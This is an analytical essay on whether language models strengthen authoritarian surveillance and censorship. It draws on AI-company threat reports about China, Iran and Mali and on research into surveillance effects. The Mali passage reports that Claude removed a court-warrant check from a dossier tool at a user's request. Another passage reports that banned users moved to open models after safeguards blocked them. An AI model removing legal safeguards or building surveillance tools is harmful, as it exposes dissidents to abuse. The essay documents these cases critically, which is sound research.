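Yang's result with Twitter suggests a way around the problem. Today's large language models are trained on large amounts of text from many countries, including uncensored Chinese text, so a government that uses one already has some of the foreign data that helped in his experiment. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) describes this exchange between political systems, in which censored text affects AI built in democracies and text from democracies provides valuable information for AI.

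Models built under Chinese censorship may also retain information that they omit from their answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on 646 politically sensitive topics. Only 12 produced an error or an empty answer. On many of the others, the model's written reasoning contained material that its final answer left out or reframed, especially when the topic involved the government or a call to mobilise. Censorship that works mainly on the final answer would leave the model able to recognise the sensitive material that censors want to find.

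In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, thinks that foreign data has limited value. He writes that people on Weibo and WeChat use coded language that differs sharply from political talk on Western platforms. He also cites academic simulations in which foreign data does not make up for the bias in domestic data. This is compatible with Farrell's account, because an improvement can be significant and still leave a large gap. Law finds that human reviewers still make the final decision on ambiguous posts.

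He also writes that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read", but one of his own examples suggests otherwise. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user then reported that a joke about immortality never reached the colleague he had sent it to. Censors had already dealt with the new subject. According to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, Chinese platforms generally use keyword lists for automated censorship, so a person who understands why a word has become sensitive can add it. Automated censorship does not need to anticipate every idea as long as somebody is watching for new ones.

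Language models also learn from what governments publish. Fortune (2026) reports an audit that put 6,051 prompts about 37 countries to several American models. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably when prompted in the country's main language than in English. A model that has learned a government's account of itself might underestimate how angry people are. However, the audit tested how models describe countries, which is a different task from deciding whether a worker's message is a complaint.

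Yang's finding therefore probably applies less to large models, though nobody seems to have repeated his experiment with one. A model trained on reports of strikes in fifty countries will usually recognise a complaint about unpaid overtime, even if the local press never prints one. It is more likely to misjudge something that only local people understand, or that acquired its meaning recently.

### Coded language

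People who know that software reads their messages can change how they write. A common method in Chinese is to replace a word with one that sounds similar. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) takes its title from an example in online reviews, where "newspaper" stands for "not good" because the Chinese word sounds like "not good" said quickly. When researchers tested models on detecting such ambiguous homophones, GPT-5-mini scored 63 out of 100 on the F1 measure and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59. Both are small, cheap models of the sort a censor might run on millions of messages. Stronger models would probably do better but cost more.

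Censors can also improve their tools. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, built a program that uncovers disguised insults by comparing phrases with a list of offensive words and a map of which characters sound alike. It worked well on two Chinese datasets. The method depends on the list containing the right word, so it handles familiar disguises better than new expressions. New expressions stay difficult because their meanings shift over time and between communities (*CIBuzzBench*, 2026).

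Evasion also makes it harder for the people who use it to organize in large numbers. If Kos and nine workmates agree to call the strike "the picnic", their messages may pass unnoticed. To bring the whole port out on strike, they would have to explain the code to thousands of strangers, some of whom would pass it on to the police. Codes work for a mass protest only if everyone understands them without explanation, as with the blank sheets of paper that Chinese protesters held up in November 2022.

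### Officials who game the numbers

Officials, like citizens, adapt to being measured. Anastasopoulos and Lian invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. *Juking the Stats*, an article on Chinese economic data, argues that higher leaders save on auditing by judging lower officials on a few statistics, which tempts those officials to make the statistics look better.

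A predictive system gives officials new ways to do this. If the capital wants a calm district, the district chief can close alerts as false alarms without investigating them. Suppose the system flags 100 workers who are planning strikes, and officials mark 40 of them as harmless. If engineers then retrain the model on those decisions, it learns to treat much of what strike organisers do as harmless. Next year it will raise fewer alerts in that district, which will look even calmer. Farrell expects such feedback loops to be worse under authoritarian rule, because fewer people can openly point out the mistakes.

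If the central government instead rewards officials for catching opponents, they can choose from thousands of innocent people with high risk scores. An officer who needs ten arrests can pick the ten people least able to defend themselves and report that the system identified them correctly. These wrongful arrests would then enter the training data as correct predictions.

Leaders could have staff from another province check a random sample of closed cases. Even 100 cases should reveal whether officials wrongly closed a large share, provided that the inspectors can find out the truth and have no reason to protect their colleagues. Software makes such a check easier because it can pick the cases and collect the files. But the inspectors may learn that reporting many errors is unwelcome in the capital and could hurt their own careers.

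### Opponents the police already know

Both arguments are much weaker when the police watch people they already suspect. Suppose they keep a list of 1,000 petitioners and former detainees, including Kos, and 100 of them are organising something. The system whose flags were nearly always wrong in the general population would flag 99 of the organisers and only nine others. It is no more accurate, but organisers are much more common on this list than in the general population.

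Distorted data also matters less here. Kos can stop writing about the strike, but she still has to travel to the port, and the police can see that her phone is there without having to judge which words signal dissent. In Moscow, the metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had demonstrated alone in 2019. He later won a case at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violated the right to privacy.

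A system that is mediocre at judging messages can still be useful to the police. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined an automated censorship product from a leading Chinese internet company and found a notable gap between its decisions and those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Officers who have such a profile can interpret a suspect's messages, including jokes, themselves.

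A scan of known people's contacts, such as those who signed Kos's petition, would also produce proportionally fewer false alarms than a scan of random residents.

### Governments that tolerate false alarms

The calibration dilemma also assumes that punishing innocent people harms the government in some way. *How to Not Catch Terrorists* (Schneier, 2007) makes a comparison with banks, which accept many false alarms about card fraud because each one requires only a phone call to the customer. Schneier thought terrorism was different because real plots are so rare. A government that responds to an alert with a warning call or a cancelled train ticket is closer to the bank's position. Officials in Xinjiang did not need to rely on such minor responses, and sent nearly two-thirds of the people on one week's list to detention.

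Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that anger builds as these errors accumulate, and that governments then swing between tightening and abrupt loosening, a pattern they call threshold whiplash. Their main example is China's retreat from its strict pandemic controls in December 2022, after nationwide protests. The example is only partly relevant, because those controls were meant to stop a virus and affected nearly everyone. They also note that economic and administrative strain helped end the controls. A system that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the population for political reasons would harm far fewer people, and the other 99 percent might never hear of them.

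Rarity also matters less for deterrence than for detection. Suppose the police punish everyone the system flags, and it flags 1 percent of workers who plan nothing and 99 percent of those who organise a strike. If organisers are rare enough, 999 of every 1,000 people punished will have planned nothing. Each worker still has a strong reason not to organise a strike, because doing so raises his risk of punishment from 1 percent to 99 percent, however few real opponents there are.

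That difference shrinks if organisers learn to avoid detection, or if the police lower the threshold so far that they flag a large share of harmless people. It also depends on whether people can tell what the system is looking for. A family that the police visit because it used too much electricity cannot work out from the visit how to stay safe.

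## Reports of security agencies using language models

The most detailed evidence that security agencies use language models comes from AI companies, which can read what their customers type and sometimes find a security service among them. Anthropic describes surveillance operations that it found on its Claude models between January and July 2026, run by commercial vendors or by people working for governments in Mali, Iran and China. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published threat reports since February 2024, and several describe Chinese users who seemed to work for the police or other state bodies.

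Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China, and Chinese agencies can run Chinese models on their own computers, so the two companies probably catch individuals and contractors more often than whole ministries. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI judged that the uses it had linked to the Chinese government appeared to be "individual rather than institutional". Both companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones, so its report can't be used to estimate how common such work is. Both also compete with the Chinese developers whose models the police could use instead.

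### One consultant and three phone networks

In Mali, a single Claude subscriber built Lakana 360, a platform that collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of the country's mobile operators, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, working with the state intelligence service, ANSE.

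The service also had trouble linking SIM cards to people, because some people own several cards and others share one. Lakana 360 looks for the same voice on different cards and matches people against the national biometric civil registry and other state registries. If Irena Kos lived in Bamako and bought a second card to call the dockers, a shopkeeper might have registered it in his own name, but her voice would still connect it to her first card.

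Claude wrote software for the platform, as what Anthropic calls the consultant's "primary engineering workforce", but does not run it. A language model on the agency's own computers writes the intelligence dossiers on individual phone numbers. The Stasi's computing centre had almost 400 people by 1980 and still could not build what the departments wanted in reasonable time. The consultant had an easier job, because databases and speech recognition software already existed. Even so, a shortage of programmers now looks like a much smaller obstacle for a poor state than it was for East Germany.

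One gap that the platform closed was a legal safeguard. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. The component that writes the dossiers originally required a warrant, but Claude removed that requirement at the user's request. The component became part of a "national pipeline" in which the legal check is off by default and the agency keeps the data indefinitely. Removing such a check once meant persuading several officials at the phone companies and the courts to ignore it.

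Lakana 360 is weaker evidence about rivalry between agencies. A government can compel a phone company far more easily than one ministry can compel another, and Anthropic does not explain how the intelligence service got access to other bodies' registries. Still, the case fits poorly with the theory of coup-proofing. Mali's military rulers took power through coups in 2020 and 2021, so they have reason to fear another, yet they let one service listen to everyone's phone. They may have given a rival service its own system that Anthropic might not know about.

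It is also unclear what the agency has done with the platform. Anthropic notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, but it does not connect any of these cases to Lakana 360.

### Two Iranian units and one case system

Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it linked to two Iranian units. It is highly confident that both units belonged to paramilitary domestic security bodies. One had seven departments and offices across the country's provinces, and the other worked from the city of Qom. Both entered what they collected into Arman, a shared case-management system.

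The units shared no staff or code, but each independently used Claude to solve the same technical and usability problems with Arman. One unit had Claude write a new web interface for Arman, working from the system's source code. The Qom unit used Claude in place of an engineering department and built, among other things, a browser extension that harvested people's identities from social networks.

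Stasi departments with similar complaints had set up their own databases, but the Iranian units could adapt the screens to their needs and still feed the shared system. This is good evidence that language models weaken one practical reason for keeping separate files. But the two units solved the same problem separately, which suggests that nobody at the centre was coordinating them. Easier programming let them work around the poor coordination but did not fix it.

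It is harder to tell how far Arman connects the provinces' information. Anthropic calls it a federated system, in which provincial units feed central infrastructure. An officer in Qom may be able to read another province's files, or may only be able to send his own to the center. If he can only send files, the system could close the gap between the capital and the provinces without giving the provinces any more access to one another's information.

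A third Iranian user designed parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined licence-plate recognition with the interception of phones' identifiers, which could suggest which phone was travelling in which car. Anthropic reports only the design work, so this is evidence that an Iranian agency wanted such a platform, not that it has one.

### Train tickets and police records in China

In 2025, a ChatGPT user who probably had links to a Chinese government entity asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025). The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people they had classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. These data are much like the railway tickets and police file in Kos's case.

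The user did not ask ChatGPT to build the tool, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it. The tool was still being proposed in 2025, years after police in Xinjiang had linked checkpoint data to official records, so local authorities elsewhere may not yet have had this link. The user could also have been a salesman offering a new version of an existing tool.

Another user asked ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' names. A chatbot that searches the open web can read as well as a good analyst but cannot access the state's files, so a security service gains much more by connecting a model to its own databases.

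A Chinese municipal cyber police unit seems to have used a language model to combine information from separate systems. According to Anthropic, the unit used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, to extract material through a web browser, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. An agent working through an officer's screens can copy results from several systems into one report without any department agreeing to connect them, but it would normally reach only what the officer could already open. Anthropic does not name the database, so it is unclear whether it held other departments' records or only police records.

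Chinese police have wanted to combine their data for some time. According to *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, in the newsletter NetAskari, they had always struggled with having far more data than they could process, and a major effort to bring big-data analysis to officers began in 2017. NetAskari also found a police dashboard that draws in telecom data, links people who travel together, live together or share contacts, and has a tab that recommends what to do about a person. Bitter Winter, a magazine that covers human rights in China, cautions that the find does not confirm that any police force uses the dashboard. The find does show what developers believe the police want to buy.

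In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of documents and source code leaked from Geedge Networks and related institutions behind China's internet filter, according to OECD's *Massive Leak Exposes AI-Powered Censorship and Surveillance Behind China's Great Firewall* (2025). Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes minutes in which Geedge's research teams were still exploring how language models could make sense of enormous volumes of intercepted data, including location histories. Geedge has supplied its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, so if the work succeeds, governments with few engineers of their own may be able to buy the result.

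### Whether one office replaced many teams

Anthropic's strongest claim about analyst capacity is that a Chinese religious-affairs unit went from many teams to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. The claim comes from the overview of the surveillance cases, and Axios repeated it.

The case study supports the narrower claim that one operator ran four streams of work at once, giving Claude sources in several languages and getting back Chinese-language dossiers, "clue reports" and daily digests based on internal templates. The subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Anthropic concludes that the operator used Claude to do the work of a team of analysts, but the text of the case study mentions no earlier teams and gives no monthly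 total.

Anthropic may know more than it published, and the two accounts are compatible. But a model can do a team's work without replacing the team. An office that never had enough analysts might use a model to compile dossiers it would otherwise have skipped, which would expand surveillance without eliminating any jobs. The service would have become cheaper to run only if the model had replaced analysts.

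If the total is right, the output would be difficult to check. If the office produced 2,000 investigations a month, or about 90 each working day, an officer who spent five minutes on each would need seven and a half hours a day just to read them. Unless the office had several officers doing this, most dossiers would either go to superiors with hardly any human check or go unread.

The other Chinese desks worked on a smaller scale. A contractor, probably serving government clients, ran an automated system that turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials. One person could read that many articles in a morning, so the contractor was probably saving time on translating, scoring and formatting, which had to be done to the same standard every day. A local state security bureau produced a similar daily briefing on overseas dissidents and civil society groups,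 then wrote a manual on the procedure for its staff.

Anthropic takes that manual as a sign that AI is becoming part of the daily work of state security. A manual makes it easier for other officers to repeat what one has worked out. It is weaker evidence that the whole bureau follows it, since manuals often go unused. Still, it goes beyond the individual use that OpenAI reported in 2025.

### From 155,216 tweets to 39 accounts

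The larger of the two Iranian units used Claude for a bigger reading task, an analysis of 155,216 tweets that produced a list of 39 accounts belonging to Iran's opposition and diaspora. At the pace of Staab and colleagues' readers, one person would need about 3,000 hours to read the tweets, more than a year and a half of full-time work.

The saving was probably smaller in practice. The unit used social-network analysis, which looks at who replies to or reposts whom, and ordinary software can do that without interpreting the text. Claude would have helped mainly by judging what the posts meant, since the unit also asked it to assess what the unit regarded as opposition sentiment. The result provides little evidence about the rarity problem, because people who criticise the government on a public platform are not hiding. Anthropic does not report how many of the 39 the unit already knew, or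 whether any were included by mistake.

The same unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That is about 25 each working day, and five to six times as many people as the Stasi's Gransee office investigated in 1988. But Gransee was one rural district, while this organisation had offices across a country of roughly 90 million people. It is unclear how many of the profiles involved Claude. If the figure is accurate, the unit closely examined only a tiny share of the population.

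In June 2026 Anthropic found a commercial product meant to sort people in much larger numbers. Its operator gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each answer. Anthropic links the product to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, and thinks its customers were probably in the Persian Gulf. Staab and colleagues had tested this sort of inference on Reddit users, but this was a product that a ministry could buy. It was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account, and there was no sign that anyone had used it against real targets.

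### Languages that nobody in the office speaks

Some material goes unread because no one on the staff knows the language. Anthropic describes a Chinese operation that tracked Uyghurs in Syria, including some who had joined the new Syrian army. Software had copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into structured records in Chinese, matched identities across platforms and picked out people who might be open to recruitment. The operator spoke no Arabic but talked with targets over several days, with Claude translating the replies.

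Translation lets a service with no Arabic speakers read Arabic messages that it could not read however many Chinese readers it hired, so it does more than speed up existing work. It also spares the service from recruiting people from the communities it watches, whose loyalty it might doubt. Anthropic assesses with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

China has the same problem at home, where many people speak dialects that an officer from another province cannot follow. In The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, the head of the police department at iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, said its speech model recognised 202 Chinese dialects and 74 foreign languages. He also said the software could infer whether an emergency caller was describing a crime indirectly. These are a salesman's claims about his own product,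 but software that could understand indirect speech, rather than just detect keywords, would make tapped telephones much more useful.

### Chinese police and Chinese models

American companies cannot see how Chinese models are used, so evidence of that use comes from tenders, police journals and leaks. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of military procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models, all from a six-month period. The military's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these were a very small share, although many other purchases never become public.

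Cheung and Lau's evidence on the police comes mostly from articles in Chinese police and security journals, which describe models that combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the street. Cheung and Lau say that most of these uses were still pilots in 2025, and that the police mainly used DeepSeek to draft documents and for other basic tasks. They cite Pei's 2024 book on Chinese surveillance to support this. The book is good evidence that local police work takes a lot of people, but it can't establish how officers use DeepSeek, which by Cheung and Lau's own account spread through the Chinese state during 2025.

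Weber, writing in the same month, thought the change had gone further. He describes language models taking over the control-room job of commanding and coordinating police units, and says they can suggest where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs. His main examples come from cities such as Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, while Cheung and Lau describe local bureaus in general. Both accounts could be right if a few rich cities are well ahead of the rest. In that case, the most impressive systems would be weak evidence of what happens to a petitioner in a poor county.

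Tenders give a better idea of what ordinary cities and counties are buying. Security Today's *China is building the world's largest AI-powered surveillance system* summarises a Financial Times investigation of these tenders. Over two years, Chinese manufacturers have brought out cameras with built-in language models, which let an officer search video by typing a phrase such as "woman in a red hat". Yaodu, a county-level authority, wanted about 175 high-resolution cameras with video analysis. Police in the city of Datong asked for cameras that could identify a person's sex, posture and clothing. A tender shows that an office wanted the cameras and had a budget for them, but not that they work as advertised.

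*The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), combines such procurement documents with company filings, job advertisements and tests of the models. It concludes that the Chinese authorities are using language models to automate censorship, enhance surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The report is stronger evidence than any single leak because it checks several kinds of record against one another, and a company that exaggerates in a sales document has less reason to do so in a job advertisement.

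One leak is relevant to Yang's argument that repression deprives models of useful examples. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes a database of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive content. They include a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against corrupt police who were shaking down businesspeople. So the censors had plenty of grievances to learn from, even in a country that punishes many of the people who voice them. But the database omits anything people were too frightened to write, which was Yang's main concern.

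Another leak describes a planned system whose quotas could distort its results. GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose clients include the national internet regulator, planned to collect at least 50,000 news articles related to Taiwan and sort the people in them into four groups: hardliner, friendly, swing and objective. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), each group was to have at least 1,000 key people. If only 600 key people were undecided, staff would have to put 400 others in the swing group to meet the quota, and a more accurate model would not prevent those errors.

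### Briefings with the answer built in

Rulers receive bad information partly because officials slant their reports. Language models did not remove this slant in the Chinese cases, because users wrote it into the instructions. The religious-affairs operator told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and to call the Tibetan administration in exile an illegal separatist body. The contractor who summarised foreign news had rules for putting quotation marks around phrases such as "human rights violations". The state security bureau's briefings labelled major human rights organisations as hostile forces.

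The house style need not distort the facts. A supervisor who knows it can ignore the adjectives and still learn the route of a march in Vancouver, which the bureau had asked for. It is more likely to distort explanations of why people are discontented. The Stasi's analysts could stop blaming Western influence in their franker paper of September 1989 because they had read the material themselves and changed their minds. A model with a fixed template will probably keep attributing discontent to hostile forces until somebody rewrites the template.

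Scoring each item for political sensitivity, as the contractor had Claude do, can also hide important ones. A petition about unpaid overtime in Kos's factory contains no banned slogan and criticises no leader, so it might rank below a foreign newspaper's editorial about the Communist Party. An official who read only the top of the list would then miss a complaint that was about to cause a strike.

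### From a name to an arrest

In one case, a user whom Anthropic links to a police academy got Claude to produce guidance on ten private Chinese citizens, with a type of "control" for each, including intercepting people on their way to petition the authorities, summoning them for coercive talks, and closely watching their movements and communications. The user was apparently a student, so this may have been an exercise, though the people were real. Anthropic does not know whether any officer acted on the guidance.

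OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives more detail on how much human work remains. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked the model to polish status reports on what he called "cyber special operations", campaigns to silence critics at home and abroad. According to one draft, his province had 300 operators, and other drafts mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The drafts also described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with Chinese models run on local computers. They listed DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 among the models that teams in the province had tried.

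These units reportedly had both AI and hundreds of staff. Unlike the religious-affairs desk, they ran fake accounts, filed false complaints about dissidents' posts and harassed people offline as well as online. One report described officers arresting and interrogating a young woman suspected of a pro-Taiwan tweet. Another described police making false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord. A model can draft such accusations, but in these reports people still delivered them. OpenAI could not confirm the staffing figures, and an official writing about the effort for his superiors had reason to exaggerate its size.

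### Lower costs and familiar targets

Anthropic found that in nearly every surveillance case the operators targeted dissidents and diaspora communities that their governments had long pursued. These included democracy activists from Hong Kong, Tibetans, Falun Gong followers, and Iranian minorities and opponents of the regime abroad. Jacob Klein told Axios that AI makes such work cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, but neither he nor Anthropic's report gives a figure for the savings.

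The finding fits the earlier arithmetic, in which software helps far more with a list of known people than with a search for unknown ones. But the way Anthropic finds its cases could exaggerate the finding, because operations against familiar targets are easier to spot. Investigators who see dossiers on Tibetan monks will recognise Chinese state surveillance at once. They would have more trouble recognising an official who had begun to screen a new and unremarkable group, such as delivery drivers who complain about pay.

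Lower costs can also let agencies monitor more people within a category they already target. The religious-affairs dossiers covered private citizens as well as cardinals, and one concerned an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. Two analysts would probably have started with the cardinals and never reached the instructor. Mali is the clearest exception to Klein's summary, because a platform that collects from every phone network has no particular target until an officer enters a number.

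### What the companies could not see

An AI company rarely learns whether an operation worked, but it can look for public responses to propaganda. OpenAI searched the web for a hashtag that the Chinese law-enforcement user had mentioned in a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, and found it on several platforms. Hardly anyone had responded, and no video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views. The user himself reported that his unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms and that fewer than 150 of them received more than 300 shares or comments.

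In surveillance cases, Anthropic cannot tell from the data on its own servers whether a dossier helped the police stop a petitioner at a railway station or was never opened. To learn whether the state became better at finding or controlling people, the company would need evidence from the police or from the people they watched.

OpenAI also cannot see what users do after they switch to another company's model. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users with a vocabulary typical of Chinese police, who asked about protests, petitioning and crowd movements in Shanghai. They wanted a concept for a system that would collect posts by "key persons", store them, analyse their videos and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, and no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI could not tell which institution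 the users belonged to, or whether they went on to build the system with a Chinese model.

The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it in mid-October 2025. At the end of the month, the same user returned with a status report to polish, which made clear that the campaign had continued without ChatGPT. Klein has also seen users move to open-source models, which anyone can download and run, after Anthropic's safeguards or bans created too much friction. These users may lose little by switching, because summarising, translating and formatting do not need the strongest model available. None of Anthropic's surveillance cases involved its most capable models.

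Bans work best while a system is still being built. Anthropic stopped the Gulf product at the pilot stage, although its makers could start again with another model. In Mali it acted too late, because the agency already had Lakana 360 on its own computers, with a local model to write the dossiers. The ban took away the consultant's programming help, but the platform kept running.

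## Does more surveillance bring more control?

AI companies rarely learn what a security service achieves with their models. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure such results by comparing places that had more surveillance with places that had less.

Simply comparing surveillance with unrest is misleading because governments watch most closely where they expect trouble. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that Chinese police bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. Someone who only counted purchases and protests might conclude that facial recognition causes protests. The better studies therefore look at places that received surveillance for reasons unrelated to the public mood there.

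### Informers, trust and obedience

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, found such a reason in how the Stasi was organised. The central government in Berlin made nearly all decisions in East Germany, and the districts carried them out. But each Stasi district office chose its own methods, including how heavily to rely on informers. So two neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could have similar economies and histories but very different numbers of informers.

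The researchers compared such neighbours using surveys of people from these counties taken after German reunification. The average county had 3.8 active informers per 1,000 inhabitants. An additional 1.4 per 1,000, one standard deviation across counties, reduced people's trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, cut their monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People from counties with more informers were also less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote, although the Stasi no longer existed.

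People who distrust strangers and avoid politics are harder to organise, so this is some evidence of control. But all the outcomes date from after 1990, so we can't use them to judge whether the heavily watched counties were any calmer in 1989. The comparison would also be misleading if something besides surveillance changed at the district borders. Ambitious district leaders might have brought both more informers and worse management, though Lichter and his co-authors point out that the districts had very little power of their own.

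Digital surveillance may not do the same damage, since a camera does not make people wonder which of their workmates is reporting on them. In the abstract of a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), the political scientist Xu Xu reports that digital and in-person surveillance both deter Chinese citizens from taking part in politics. Xu expects digital surveillance to spread without much resistance because it is less intrusive.

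Hager and Krakowski's *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2022, corrected in 2024) at first seemed to show that surveillance could backfire in communist Poland. They studied the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south, and counted 276 protests and strikes that the independent trade union Solidarność and its allies held there between 1980 and 1986. They measured quieter resistance by the value of the unpaid Saturday work that the state expected of everyone, because people who resented it often signed the attendance list and did nothing.

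Municipalities had more protests in years when they had more secret police officers, but the police may have sent officers where they expected strikes. To address this problem, Hager and Krakowski used the secret police's recruitment of Catholic priests. Around 1950, the police began pressing priests to spy for them, often using compromising information, and these priests helped recruit other informers. The Church, which opposed the regime, had mostly assigned priests to fill vacancies. Whether a town had a priest vulnerable to blackmail was therefore largely a matter of chance, and this partly determined how many officers the town had decades later.

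Hager and Krakowski's original analysis suggested that officers caused protests. They attributed this to anger and to dissidents' need to prove that they were not spies, which led one dissident to go on a public hunger strike. But they had left their control variables out of the second stage of a two-stage calculation. When they put the controls back, the estimated effect of an extra officer on protests fell from 0.154 to 0.038 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero with 216 municipalities. The estimated reduction in shirking of Saturday work grew slightly, to 0.17 standard deviations.

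Additional secret police seem to have made Poles more obedient in small things, with no clear effect on whether they went on strike. Even the increase in obedience is open to doubt, because officials recorded the value of the Saturday work, and those with more secret police nearby had more reason to inflate it.

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance*, make a similar distinction for China. They argue that digital monitoring is a tool of everyday government as well as a way to repress opponents, because people regulate themselves and watch one another. They also argue that the effect fades as people get used to the cameras and learn what they can get away with. If so, a study done soon after a system is installed will overstate its long-term effect.

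For dictatorships in general, the evidence on protest points the other way from the first Polish results. In *Preventing Dissent*, Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024) compared 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010 and found less protest in the years when a country had a secret police force. The difference was larger than the fall in protest in Poland after communism ended. It remained when they controlled for how far the ruler had divided the security forces, so coup-proofing alone does not explain it.

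Choulis and colleagues record only whether a secret police force existed, so their measure cannot show what a larger or better-informed force would add, which is what matters to a government buying software. Much of the evidence also comes from countries that founded or abolished a force, often when the regime itself changed. When they compared only years within the same regime, the estimate became less precise.

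### A linked police database

China's Golden Shield Project is the closest thing to a test of closing the integration gap. The Ministry of Public Security proposed it in 1998, and its first phase linked local population registers to one another, to a police watchlist, and to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a petitioner on the watchlist bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the petitioner's local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. By 2005, police in a town with a finished system could have connected Kos's tickets with her old detention, if they had put her on the watchlist.

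About 40 prefectures, the level of government between province and county, had complete surveillance systems by 2005, and some 280 did not. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) compares how much each group changed afterwards. If security spending had risen by 30 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second, Xu would have attributed the extra 10 percentage points to the system.

Xu estimates that the finished systems raised county spending on police, prosecutors and courts by at least 3.6 percent and at most 11.6 percent. These figures mostly exclude the cost of the systems themselves, which Beijing paid. Over the same period, spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with finished systems, and the total shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending. Xu's explanation is that once a government can identify its serious opponents,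 it arrests them and no longer has to buy off the whole population.

About 660 pilot counties and districts completed the second phase, which added street cameras, in 2008, 2010 or 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a database kept by a US congressional commission. The average for all counties was 0.13 new political prisoners a year, and pilot counties had about 0.095 more than the others. That is a large relative increase, but it comes to only about 63 people a year across the pilot counties. The true number is probably higher, since the database misses many cases. Still, such a small number suggests that the police were targeting particular activists.

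More spending and more prisoners do not prove that a county became calmer. The police may have been finding opponents they would once have missed, or there may have been more opponents to find. Another weakness is that Xu identified the 40 prefectures from a list of those the ministry had commended for excellent work. Ambitious police chiefs might have both finished the system early and won bigger budgets. Spending followed similar trends in both groups before 2005, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

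By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that citizens may have learned to hide. Prisoner counts would be the same in both cases, although the first would be a success for the police and the second a failure.

### Facial recognition and protest weather

Beraja and colleagues measured unrest directly, using news reports of 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020. They also collected 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial recognition companies. Because police bought more facial recognition after unrest, the researchers needed a cause of protest that police could not influence, and they chose the weather.

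They had a program search 18 weather measures and their combinations for the conditions that best predicted unrest. Such weather led to fewer incidents in prefectures where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in those where they had bought less. If it normally brings eight extra incidents, they estimate that a prefecture with one standard deviation more police facial recognition would have six extra incidents, and one with a similar increase in high-resolution cameras as well would have about four. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest.

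This last result matters for the integration gap because cameras only collect pictures, while facial recognition links the faces in them to people's records. The Chinese police seem to have gained little control from collecting more data until they could also link it. No other statistical study supports this idea as directly.

The evidence is weaker than the fractions suggest. The basic result is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, although it became firmer when the researchers allowed for differences in population. Police also chose whether to buy facial recognition, so the purchases were not random as the weather was. Police who bought it may also have recruited more informers or become better at keeping incidents out of the news, and either would produce the same pattern in the data. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations. For example,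 facial recognition bought by hospitals, banks and schools had no comparable effect, which counts against the idea that well-run cities simply buy more technology.

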